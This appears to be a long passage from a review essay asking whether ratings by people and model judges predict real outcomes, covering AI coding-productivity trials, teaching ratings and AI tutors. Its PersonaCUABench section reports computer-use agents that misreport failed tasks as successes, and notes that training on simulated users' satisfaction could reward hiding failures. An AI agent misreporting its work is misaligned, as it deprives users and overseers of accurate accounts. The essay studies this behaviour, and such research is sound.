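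Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

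The outcome was the change in working time, including time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the code:

$$S = \frac{\text{mean time with AI allowed}}{\text{mean time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Becker and colleagues estimated $S$ at +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. Their regression used the developers' own forecasts to adjust for the difficulty of each task. The table compares this estimate with what people expected and applies each figure to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

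| | Change in time | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

The interval only just excludes zero, so the slowdown is less certain than the headline suggests. It is much clearer that the developers were wrong, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving they believed in.

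The developers' forecasts correlated with actual time at 0.64 on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. They could tell long tasks from short ones, but were wrong about whether they worked faster with or without AI. A model judge could similarly score items in roughly the right order and still favour the worse of two tools.

Using the tools for weeks did little to correct developers' belief that AI sped them up. A developer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, just as a paid rater never learns how an answer turned out. One participant, who maintains a browser-like project called jsdom, wrote on domenic.me that one of his AI tasks took over four hours instead of the 30 minutes he had estimated. Even then, he could still wonder whether it would have taken longer without help. He concluded that AI had slowed him down even though it felt faster.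 AI also made repetitive work more engaging, so he and others may have mistaken more enjoyable work for faster work.

The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the rest, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Both findings are evidence against inexperience as the cause of the slowdown, which some people had suggested. The jsdom maintainer, who was new to such agents, also doubts this explanation because he found the tool easy to learn. But with so few developers, comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

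A better objection is that the setting was unusually hard for AI. The developers knew their code thoroughly, the projects were large, and much of what a newcomer would need to know was not written down. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: these three, the developers' excessive optimism about AI, and the tools' unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. The result is compatible with AI saving developers a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server.

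The developers might also have used the extra time to do more work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the quality of the submitted work was similar, and developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others. The developers timed themselves, which could introduce errors, but other measures of the outcome showed a similar slowdown.

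### Measurements of newer tools

METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools from early 2025 and struggled to measure the effect of later ones. It began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had changed task time by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

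The experiment also missed many of the people and tasks that mattered most. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to log their time.

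METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by then, and that its estimates likely understate the gain. But it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025.

The case for a larger gain depends partly on the developers' own expectations about the tasks they withheld. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers' forecasts apparently helped to identify where AI would save more time, even if the developers overestimated how much.

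A newer design gives every participant an AI, so nobody has to work without one. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model helped more on this task, but the pilot doesn't show how much time either model saved compared with working unaided.

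Surveys are easier to run, but they collect the same kind of belief that proved wrong in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI. It asked about value because people may use AI for extra work they would otherwise skip, such as a quick interactive display of their data. According to the publisher O'Reilly, respondents reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. That could be right for current tools, but the survey has no measured results to check the answers against, and METR still considers developers' reports of very high speed-ups potentially quite unreliable.

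### Expected and actual savings on simple tasks

People show the same optimism about everyday work. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In the second experiment, one group predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with a chatbot. Another group did the tasks, randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot.

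| | Predicted seconds | Measured seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saving | 55.7 | 7.5 |

People predicted their unaided time quite well, but tasks done with AI took twice as long as they expected. The measured time saving from AI was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier version of each task, people took 70.2 seconds with AI and 60.2 seconds without it. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 48.7 seconds across all the tasks, which the predictors may not have considered.

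AI did make the work feel easier. On a seven-point scale of mental effort, people who worked alone reported 2.36 and those who used AI reported 1.74. The reduction of 0.62 was smaller than the 0.90 people had predicted, but it gives users a reason to like the tool even when it saves no time. Ratings of helpfulness, and judges trained on them, could reflect this lower mental effort.

The third experiment tested whether practice corrects the error. Participants first did two tasks, either alone or with AI, and then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose AI 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to think that the easy tasks would be quicker without AI.

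The study took its predictions and its measurements from different people, so it can show that the predictions were wrong on average, but not whether any individual misjudged. Its tasks were also deliberately trivial, and a chatbot that adds ten seconds to an arithmetic problem may still save hours when someone is writing a program.

### Acceptance rates and time saved

The vendor of a coding assistant can see immediately how many suggestions programmers accept, but needs an experiment to measure time saved, so the acceptance rate is an attractive surrogate. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a study of GitHub Copilot users in which the acceptance rate was the measure most strongly correlated with how productive programmers felt. However, METR's trial suggests that feeling productive is weak evidence of being productive.

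Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared acceptance with actual performance. They gave 243 programmers, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. A control group worked without AI, and each of the other programmers had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. A task counted as complete when the code passed a set of hidden tests.

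Three families of model appeared in both forms. The acceptance rates below are for the typing suggestions only, while the times combine both forms.

| | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

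CodeLlama-34b ranked last on acceptance and helpfulness, yet it saved programmers almost as much time as GPT-3.5. In chat, programmers using it finished tasks 22.8% faster than those using CodeLlama-7b, with an interval from 2.8% to 38.7%. A company choosing between the two CodeLlama models based on user reactions would have picked CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time. Users complained that CodeLlama-34b's suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Its chat version also took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others, which evidently annoyed users more than it slowed their work.

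These results come from models that are long out of date, and three families are too few to estimate how strongly preferences and productivity are related. Only GPT-3.5's saving over no AI was statistically significant, and no model significantly increased the number of tasks completed. GPT-3.5 came first of the three on every measure, so the preference ranking was right about the best model but had the other two in the wrong order.

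Whether programmers kept the code they accepted matched their working times better. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it properly and then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, and found that programmers kept code from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 more often than code from CodeLlama-7b. Higher scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, also roughly went with faster work, but large differences in scores corresponded to small differences in working time. GPT-3.5's chat version scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b's, but programmers using it were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could easily be chance.

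### Satisfaction with agents that misreport failure

Someone who hands a whole task to an AI agent may know little about what it did beyond the agent's own account. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models as computer-use agents, which carry out tasks by operating websites and other software. Each model attempted 74 tasks, such as finding information online or sending a job offer. Each task came once in its original wording and four times in the words of different imaginary users, making 3,330 runs in total.

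OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra played all the users. It wrote their requests, answered the agents' questions and, in character, rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5, so the satisfaction scores are a model judge's ratings. For the 36 tasks that required an action, a program checked the final state of a replica website. Another copy of GPT-5.6-terra scored the information tasks against a rubric, so the action tasks provide a more independent result to compare with the satisfaction scores.

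The simulated users often judged failed work to be successful. Of 800 action runs that the program marked as failures, they judged 56% to be done when the agent delivered its reply. When given information about what had actually changed on the website, the same model judged 27% to be done.

Some of these failures were errors in the automatic check. A cautious user might ask the agent to draft an offer but not send it, and the program would record a failure because the original task required sending. In one such case, the user reasonably gave a rating of 5 out of 5. An automatic check is a good outcome measure only if it tests for what the user wanted.

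PersonaCUABench examined 205 other action runs that scored lower than the same model had on the original wording, excluding stops that users had requested. When the agent misreported the result, average satisfaction was 3.47 and users judged 55% of the tasks done, compared with 3.13 and 41% when it reported accurately. This is an association, since nobody randomly assigned agents to misreport results, and misreported failures may differ in other ways. But if users rely on the agent's report, this pattern is expected, and training an agent on such ratings could reward it for hiding failures.

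Users were not always satisfied when agents succeeded, either. When agents fully completed a task for one of the imaginary users, the user gave the top rating in 62.7% of runs and 3 or lower in 25.9%. With the original task wording, the figures were 84.1% and 9.5%. The imaginary users had added wishes that the original task specification did not cover.

Real users might react differently from simulated ones. PersonaCUABench cites an experiment in which 451 people replaced simulated users, and the simulated users were more polite and more verbose than the people. Li and colleagues themselves warn that simulated satisfaction can't replace feedback from people.

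### Passing tests, getting merged and lasting

Automatic tests do not depend on anyone's opinion, but they cover only part of what a project needs. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the patches they write. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three of these projects whether they would merge such patches into the project's main code. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and most of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

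The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when measured by the maintainers' decisions than by the tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

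Some rejections were about style, but in others the patch failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and the tests had missed this. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what they can do. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that open-source developers often write tests for one specific change, so other valid solutions can fail. METR found this for one of the 27 problems where maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests.

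The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, so they are human ratings rather than outcomes. METR did not measure whether the patches they accepted would have caused fewer bugs. Such ratings are also unreliable, since the maintainers disagreed with the projects' real decisions on about a third of the human patches. A judge that copied the maintainers perfectly would have made the same errors.

Merging a code change is also an early result. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output did not rise in proportion. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites similar work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI users' gains were smaller for finished releases than for individual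 code changes. It also cites He and colleagues, who found that an initial gain in speed came with a lasting rise in code complexity.

Less rigorous data from companies show a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes figures from the vendor Faros AI covering 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster. Without random assignment, these figures can't show that AI caused the bugs. But they illustrate problems that a programmer can't see when rating a suggestion, because the problems fall on reviewers or appear months later.

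None of these studies scored code with a model judge and then tracked whether developers reverted it, found defects in it or spent longer maintaining it. Such a test would need the judge's scores from before each merge and a record of what happened afterwards. Rejected patches would have no such record, but comparing strict and lenient reviewers, as Kleinberg and colleagues did with bail judges, might partly make up for this. The analyst would also have to adjust for how much people use the code, since a sound patch to a popular feature may attract more bug reports than a poor patch to a rarely used one.

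## Do ratings of teaching predict what students learn?

Students misjudge how much they learn, much as programmers misjudge how much time AI saves them. Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, a study of introductory physics students at Harvard. They randomly assigned students either to hear a polished lecture or to solve problems on the same material in small teams, then swapped the groups for a second topic. After each class, the students took a test and rated how much they had learned. They scored higher after the problem-solving classes but felt they had learned more from the lectures. A polished lecture is easy to follow, and students seem to have taken the effort of solving problems as a sign that they weren't learning.

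Universities collect similar opinions from students at the end of most courses. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) pooled studies of large courses in which several teachers taught separate groups and all the students took the same exam. Students did not learn more from the teachers they rated higher. Earlier reviews had found a moderate relationship between ratings and learning, but it came largely from small studies, which journals are more likely to publish when they find an effect.

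Bastani and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with AI tutoring. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, they gave some Turkish high-school students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice and gave others a version that offered teacher-designed hints. A third group practised without AI. Both versions improved results during practice, but in a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI. The hints prevented much of this harm, as Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) also note in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Students with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with hints thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

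A model judge that copied students' ratings would therefore tend to prefer the lecture and could fail to detect the harm done by the ordinary chatbot. Scores from the practice sessions don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they would have misled the judge too, because the students could use AI during those sessions.

### Lesson ratings and learning gains

Trained observers might judge teaching better than students do. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested whether language models can do these observers' work and whether the models' ratings predict learning. Few other studies compare models' ratings with both expert ratings and a real outcome.

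The lessons come from a large American project that filmed fourth- and fifth-grade maths teaching (ages about nine to eleven) in four school districts over three years. Experts watched the videos and rated them with two established rubrics. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) covers aspects of teaching specific to maths and is scored from 1 to 3. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) covers teaching in general and is scored from 1 to 7. The 82 raters had formal training and met regularly to keep their standards consistent.

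Hardy and Kim gave 16 language models anonymised transcripts of parts of these lessons. The models ranged from the GPT-3.5 generation to DeepSeek-V3.1 and included LearnLM, which Google designed for education. They rated seven things, such as how well the teacher managed behaviour and dealt with pupils' mistakes. Each model received three prompts: a plain instruction, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with more detail from the rubric. This produced over 100,000 ratings.

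The outcome was each teacher's value-added measure, an estimate of how much their pupils gained on tests beyond what earlier results and circumstances predict. In its simplest form, the measure for a teacher with $n$ pupils is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is pupil $i$'s score at the end of the year, and $\hat{y}_i$ is the score a statistical model predicts for that pupil. If a class averages 506 points and its predicted average was 500, the teacher's value-added is +6. This is fairer than comparing raw results, which would mostly reward teachers for having strong pupils. The project calculated value-added from both the official state exam and a separate test written for the study.

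Hardy and Kim compared the order in which each source ranked the lessons, because a model's 2 may not mean the same as an expert's 2. Imagine three lessons by different teachers:

| | Expert's rating | Model's rating | Teacher's value-added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson A | 3 | 2 | +6 |
| Lesson B | 2 | 3 | −4 |
| Lesson C | 1 | 1 | +1 |

The three lessons form three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. The expert and the model order two pairs the same way and disagree about A and B. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that match minus the share that don't, so here it is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The expert and the value-added measure also agree on two pairs and disagree about B and C, so their tau is also 0.33. But the model and the value-added measure agree only that A beats C, so their tau is −0.33. The model matches the expert fairly well and the expert predicts learning fairly well, but the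 model still puts two of the three pairs in the wrong order.

If one source gives both lessons the same score, the pair counts as neither a match nor a mismatch, and the full formula adjusts for such ties. Hardy and Kim also used the agreement between the two tests to correct for noise in the value-added measures. This correction makes a correlation stronger but cannot change its sign.

### Sixteen models with one idea of good teaching

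The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with the experts' ratings. A model's ratings of different skills were also more closely correlated than the experts' were. For example, a model that rated a teacher highly for handling mistakes usually rated the teacher's language highly too. Hardy and Kim infer that the models share a general notion of good teaching and apply it regardless of the rubric. Transcripts of real primary-school lessons are almost absent from the internet, mainly because of privacy laws, so the models probably learned this notion from writing about teaching.

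Teachers who rated higher by that notion tended to have pupils who gained less. The table gives the models' average alignment with learning after Hardy and Kim adjusted the value-added measures for things like class size, pupils' backgrounds and how typical each lesson was of its teacher.

| What the models rated | Average tau with learning | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour management | −0.36 | −0.43 to −0.29 |
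| Dealing with pupils' mistakes | −0.23 | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| The teacher's explanations | −0.21 | −0.26 to −0.16 |
| Precise mathematical language | −0.18 | −0.23 to −0.13 |
| Warm classroom climate | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Classroom dialogue about the content | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
| Pupils' questions and reasoning | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |

Ignoring ties and the statistical adjustments, a tau of −0.23 means that a model ranks two lessons in the same order as their learning gains about 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A school that used these ratings to choose mentors for new teachers would tend to pick teachers whose students learn less.

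The main analysis, which omitted most of these adjustments and covered only four of the tasks, gave weaker but often still negative results. For dealing with mistakes, the typical model had a tau of about −0.15. Models that agreed more with the experts did not align better with learning, and many aligned worse. A few smaller or older models aligned slightly better with learning but agreed less with the experts. Hardy and Kim suspect that these models ignored the rubric and picked up superficial features that happened to correlate with higher gains in these classrooms. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did no better than comparable models without extended reasoning.

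Hardy and Kim then combined the models in two ways. First, they averaged them, giving more weight to those that scored high on a test of knowledge about teaching. For dealing with mistakes, tau fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. Second, they kept only the transcripts on which three models gave identical ratings. For behaviour management, tau was then below −0.2, whereas the values for single models had been more spread out.

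Averaging may have backfired because it removes the models' individual noise but keeps their shared bias, which here seems to favor teaching from which students learn less. The result for unanimous ratings is harder to interpret because the transcripts the models agree on may differ from the rest in other ways.

Hardy and Kim estimated how much a better model or prompt could narrow the gap between ratings and value-added measures. They put both on a common scale, squared the gap for every combination of lesson, task, model and prompt, and calculated how much of the variation in the squared gaps came from each source. The model accounted for about 7%, the prompt for 2%, and particular pairings of model and prompt for another 2%. Overall, they conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably explains only 15% of the error.

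The choice of model and prompt can affect more than that 15% of the variation. A further 19% depended on the particular combination of model, skill and lesson. In a related analysis that tracked whether ratings were too high or too low, everything involving the model or the prompt added up to as much as 56%. But a developer can't easily exploit these effects, because a model that does better on one lesson may do worse on the next, and nobody knows in advance which. The study also used only three prompts, so its estimate for prompting is very uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 58%.

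### Specialised models trained on expert ratings

A year earlier, *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) reported a more encouraging result on lessons from the same project. Hardy built small models specifically to predict the experts' ratings. In each one, an existing language model turns every sentence the teacher speaks into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second network learns to predict the ratings from those numbers. The second network predicts ratings for all 25 items in the two rubrics at once, and most of it is shared across items.

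The models learned to imitate the experts' ratings well. On CLASS, the best three models' ratings of whole lessons correlated with the experts' ratings at above 0.65. On MQI, they agreed with the human raters more closely than those raters, on average, agreed with each other.

To compare the models with learning, Hardy used canonical correlation, which relates one group of measures to another. It looks for the weights that make the weighted sum of the 25 scores correlate as strongly as possible with a weighted sum of the value-added measures:

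$$\max_{a,\,b}\ \mathrm{corr}\Big(\sum_{j} a_j s_j,\ \sum_{k} b_k v_k\Big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the model's score on item $j$, and $v_k$ is one of the teacher's value-added measures. Hardy's version uses pairwise orderings, as tau does. The results were roughly between 0.2 and 0.4 and generally rose as the models agreed more with the experts.

The pattern did not hold for some individual items, where alignment with learning got worse as training continued even though agreement with the experts improved. Hardy suggests that the models first learn general features of good teaching, which correlate with student learning, and later fit the raters' finer distinctions and errors. He concludes that perfect agreement with experts may be the wrong goal for a model meant to predict results.

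The two studies appear to conflict. Closer agreement with experts was associated with better prediction of learning in one study, but often with worse prediction in the other. There are at least three possible explanations.

The specialised models were trained on real lessons with expert ratings, while the general-purpose models relied on training from other kinds of text. Expert ratings have a slight positive correlation with learning, so the ratings of a model that imitates them closely could have one too. Hardy and Kim included the specialised models in their own comparison to check that a transcript contains enough information for the task.

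The specialised models' result also combines 25 scores, while Hardy and Kim tested one score at a time. Combining many scores can reveal a weak relationship that noise hides in any single score.

The third explanation is statistical, and it makes the encouraging result less impressive. A positive canonical correlation does not mean that pupils learn more from teachers with higher scores, because the method can give an item a negative weight. If the pupils of teachers with high marks for behaviour management learned less, the method would reverse that score and count the relationship as alignment. Even the general-purpose models' backward ratings could look useful by this standard. With so many weights to choose, the method will also find some correlation by chance, particularly in a small sample. Neither problem easily explains why the correlation rose during training, since the number of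 weights stayed the same.

Researchers could settle much of this by using the same method for both kinds of model, choosing the weights on one group of teachers and testing them on a different group. If the general-purpose models predicted learning about as well as the specialised ones once the weights were free to change sign, the problem would be how the models interpret what they detect, rather than their transcripts or training.

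### How much the learning data can show

Value-added measures are noisy because a class is a small sample. If pupils' results typically differ from their predicted results by 30 points, for reasons such as illness or luck, then chance alone will typically move the average of a class of 25 by 30 / √25 = 6 points. The teacher with +6 in the earlier example could easily be average. Hardy and Kim compare the accuracy of value-added measures to that of predicting a baseball pitcher's results from one year to the next.

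A rating also covers only several minutes of one lesson, while the value-added measure covers the whole year. A good teacher may teach badly for fifteen minutes, and even a perfectly accurate rating of those minutes would be weak evidence about the year.

Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, so it can hide a positive relationship but is unlikely to produce negative ones for all seven skills. That pattern would need a systematic cause, part of which might lie outside the models. For instance, if teachers with struggling classes spent more time on mistakes, and the value-added measure did not fully allow for how hard those classes were to teach, dealing with mistakes would appear to harm learning. Hardy and Kim adjusted for earlier results, poverty, special needs and much else, and the negative relationship became stronger. But they also adjusted for the teachers' own knowledge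 of maths. A teacher who knows more maths probably explains it better, so this adjustment may remove part of what a good rating should detect.

Transcripts also leave out much of what the experts could see, such as the children's faces, the board and who was paying attention. This may matter most for behaviour management, where the models did worst. A teacher with a calm class has little reason to mention behaviour, so good management may leave almost no trace in the text. A teacher with an unruly class may constantly praise, remind and redirect pupils, and a model could easily mistake this for skill because the lines resemble advice from a handbook. Nobody has tested this explanation, but giving models the video would be a start.

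The experts' ratings predicted learning only slightly. Hardy and Kim checked this before comparing the models and found the following for the four tasks in their main analysis.

| What the experts rated | Tau with learning | Pairs in the right order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Precise mathematical language | 0.12 | 56 in 100 |
| Behaviour management | 0.07 | 53 or 54 in 100 |
| Dealing with pupils' mistakes | 0.02 | 51 in 100 |
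| Classroom dialogue about the content | 0.02 | 51 in 100 |

Three of the four relationships passed all seven statistical checks, and the one for dealing with mistakes passed five. Earlier research that averaged many ratings found ordinary correlations with value-added of 0.09 for MQI and 0.18 for CLASS. A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to only about 3% of the variation between teachers.

So a judge that copied these experts perfectly would still predict learning poorly from a short extract. Criticising models for low correlations would be unfair when trained people with video do hardly better. The models' negative correlation with learning is more serious. The experts' correlation was weak but positive, so the models were adding errors of their own.

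Schools care about more than test scores. A teacher who makes children enjoy maths may benefit them in ways the end-of-year test doesn't measure, and a rating of classroom warmth might capture some of that benefit. The rating could therefore be useful even if it were negatively related to test gains, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that a teacher raises attainment.

The results also come from one subject, two school years and four American districts, and the models are no longer current. Newer models might do better, particularly if given video or examples of lessons and their results. But in these tests, models that scored higher on knowledge of teaching were no better at recognising good teaching, so general progress alone may not be enough.

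### Judges of AI tutors

Developers of AI tutors mostly measure the quality of the tutoring and much less often what students learn from it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 88 studies of tutors built on language models.

| What the study did | Studies |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the quality of the teaching | 77 |
| Reported some effect on a learner or a task | 34 |
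| Measured learning in real people | 10 |
| Tested transfer to new material or later retention | 1 |

Of these studies, 34 looked beyond the tutor's replies, and only ten of those measured human learning. Many of the studies were not designed to show that people learn, since some only built simulated students or ways to estimate what a student knows.

Studies that measured whether AI tutors improve learning have found mixed results. Several controlled studies found that a well-designed tutor improved learning. In another, the tutor Ruffle&Riley increased engagement but gave students no significant short-term advantage over reading. Students with long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, did not automatically use it for substantial tutoring. Adak and colleagues conclude that benefits depend on how the tutor teaches, whether students engage with it and when researchers test them.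 They also discuss tutors that developers train on a student's predicted next answer, which at least ties the training to something a student does.

*MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) validates its judge in a typical way. The benchmark has 770 maths problems from teaching videos. Each comes with images of a half-finished handwritten solution, and the AI has to help with the next step. A judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then gives one point for each of six criteria, such as spotting the key insight, carrying out the next step correctly and being brief. One criterion rewards the AI for stopping after that step instead of solving the whole problem.

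The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.725 with those of human experts. The correlation was 0.625 without rubrics written for each problem, and less than 0.4 for formulas that count overlapping words. When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with a model from another company, the two judges' scores had a correlation above 0.98. These are good results for agreement and reliability, but the benchmark simulates the students' questions, so it can't measure whether students learn from the replies.

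The judge's correlation of 0.725 with the experts puts only loose limits on how well its scores predict learning. Suppose the experts' scores for tutoring replies predict learning as well as CLASS ratings did in the earlier research, with a correlation of 0.18. The judge's own correlation with learning could then be anywhere between −0.55 and 0.81. It would be 0.13 if the judge's departures from the experts were unrelated to learning.

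The criterion about stopping after one step can greatly affect these scores. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed for learners. The study mode identified the key insight more often than ordinary GPT-4o (62% of the time compared with 53%), but it stopped after the right step less often (11% compared with 29%). Their total scores were almost the same, 3.15 and 3.21 out of 6. Whether students learn more from the study mode depends on how much each behavior helps them, and the rubric gives both equal weight. The trial by Bastani and colleagues supports holding back answers in general, but it can't show how much restraint should count relative to insight.

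Holding back also works only if the student cooperates. Educators call step-by-step support scaffolding. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark conversations with real use in over 9,000 chats from nine datasets. A model judge, GPT-5-mini, scored how much scaffolding the tutor offered, from 1 to 5, and how far the student went along with it, from −1 to +1. The student's score is high for answering the tutor's question and low for ignoring it and demanding the solution.

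| Dataset | Setting | Scaffolding offered | Student uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathTutorBench | Benchmark | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| MathDial | Benchmark | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| CoMTA | Selected chats with Khan Academy's tutor | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U | University English writing | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | University science and engineering | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | Programming coursework, no scaffolding | 1.67 | −0.02 |

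Students in tutoring benchmarks nearly always take up the tutor's scaffolding. Human volunteers or models play many of these students, and the conversation usually continues until the student has solved the problem. Real students often ignore scaffolding, even from chatbots that developers have instructed to provide it. They can skip a chatbot's question without seeming rude, and some just want to finish the exercise. Among the real chatbots that scaffolded, more scaffolding was associated with somewhat higher uptake (a rank correlation of 0.35), but the relationship varied between datasets.

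When a judge rewards a guiding question, the score assumes that the student will try to answer it and learn from the attempt. Students in a benchmark do, but a real student may type "just tell me" or switch to another chatbot that gives the answer. A tutor could therefore score higher on the benchmark with replies that drive some real students away.

Neagu and colleagues do not claim that low uptake is always bad. A student who has already struggled for hours may need a direct answer, and one who changes the subject may know exactly what they want to learn. The uptake scores also come from a judge. Two people who reviewed 282 of the chats agreed with 79% of the judge's ratings, but they could see those ratings while reviewing, which may have influenced them. The study did not measure learning, so it doesn't show how often ignoring the tutor did harm.

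### Conversations that predict later performance

Li and colleagues studied how people's behaviour in a conversation with an AI assistant related to what they could later do without help. The participants were adults playing the board games Connect Four and Othello. Each person solved one puzzle with the assistant, GPT-5.5, and then one or two similar puzzles alone. The assistant always had access to the best move and would reveal it if asked. Three language models labelled every message by what the person was doing, such as thinking aloud ("If I go there, they can block me") or asking for the solution ("What should I do now?").

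The first experiment, in which 139 people played Connect Four, suggested that these two behaviours were the ones to test. The second tested them with 111 people playing Othello, where a player's result is the number of discs they have at the end.

| Behaviour in the chat | Correlation with result while using AI | Correlation with later result alone |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | 0.36 |
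| Asking for the solution | 0.38 | −0.22 |

People who asked for the solution tended to play better while they had the assistant and worse afterwards, much like students who used the ordinary chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' trial. Anyone judging these conversations by the immediate result would have favoured the wrong behaviour. Similarly, people tended to do better later if the assistant had described the state of the board, and worse if it had simply named the best move.

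The players' own opinions were again a poor guide to what they had learned. People with the assistant finished the first puzzle with about 27 discs, compared with 22 for the 100 people who had no AI at any stage. In the later puzzles, which everyone played alone, the groups differed by a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Yet the people who had used AI rated their success in those later puzzles significantly higher.

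The models in this study had an easier task than those that rated maths lessons, because they only had to record what someone was doing. Later results showed whether that behaviour was a good sign. With a teaching rubric, the people who write it decide in advance that a behaviour is good, and the judge rates how much of it there was. If they are wrong, even a perfectly accurate judge will give misleading scores. The models' labels were reasonably accurate. Compared with a human coder's labels, they had a kappa of 0.94 for requests for the solution and 0.62 for thinking aloud.

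Li and colleagues didn't randomly assign players to think aloud, so thinking aloud may not have caused the better results. Players who explained their reasoning may simply have been more interested in the puzzle. The relationship held after adjusting for the skill players showed before the assistant appeared, but such adjustments can't account for someone's general willingness to think. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote some of the players' messages and sent them to the assistant again. A direct request for the next move produced more direct answers, while a question about the previous move produced more description of the board. This shows that what players write changes the help they get, but not that the help changes what they learn. The later puzzles also came straight after the first, so a pupil's results on an end-of-term test might depend on quite different behaviour.

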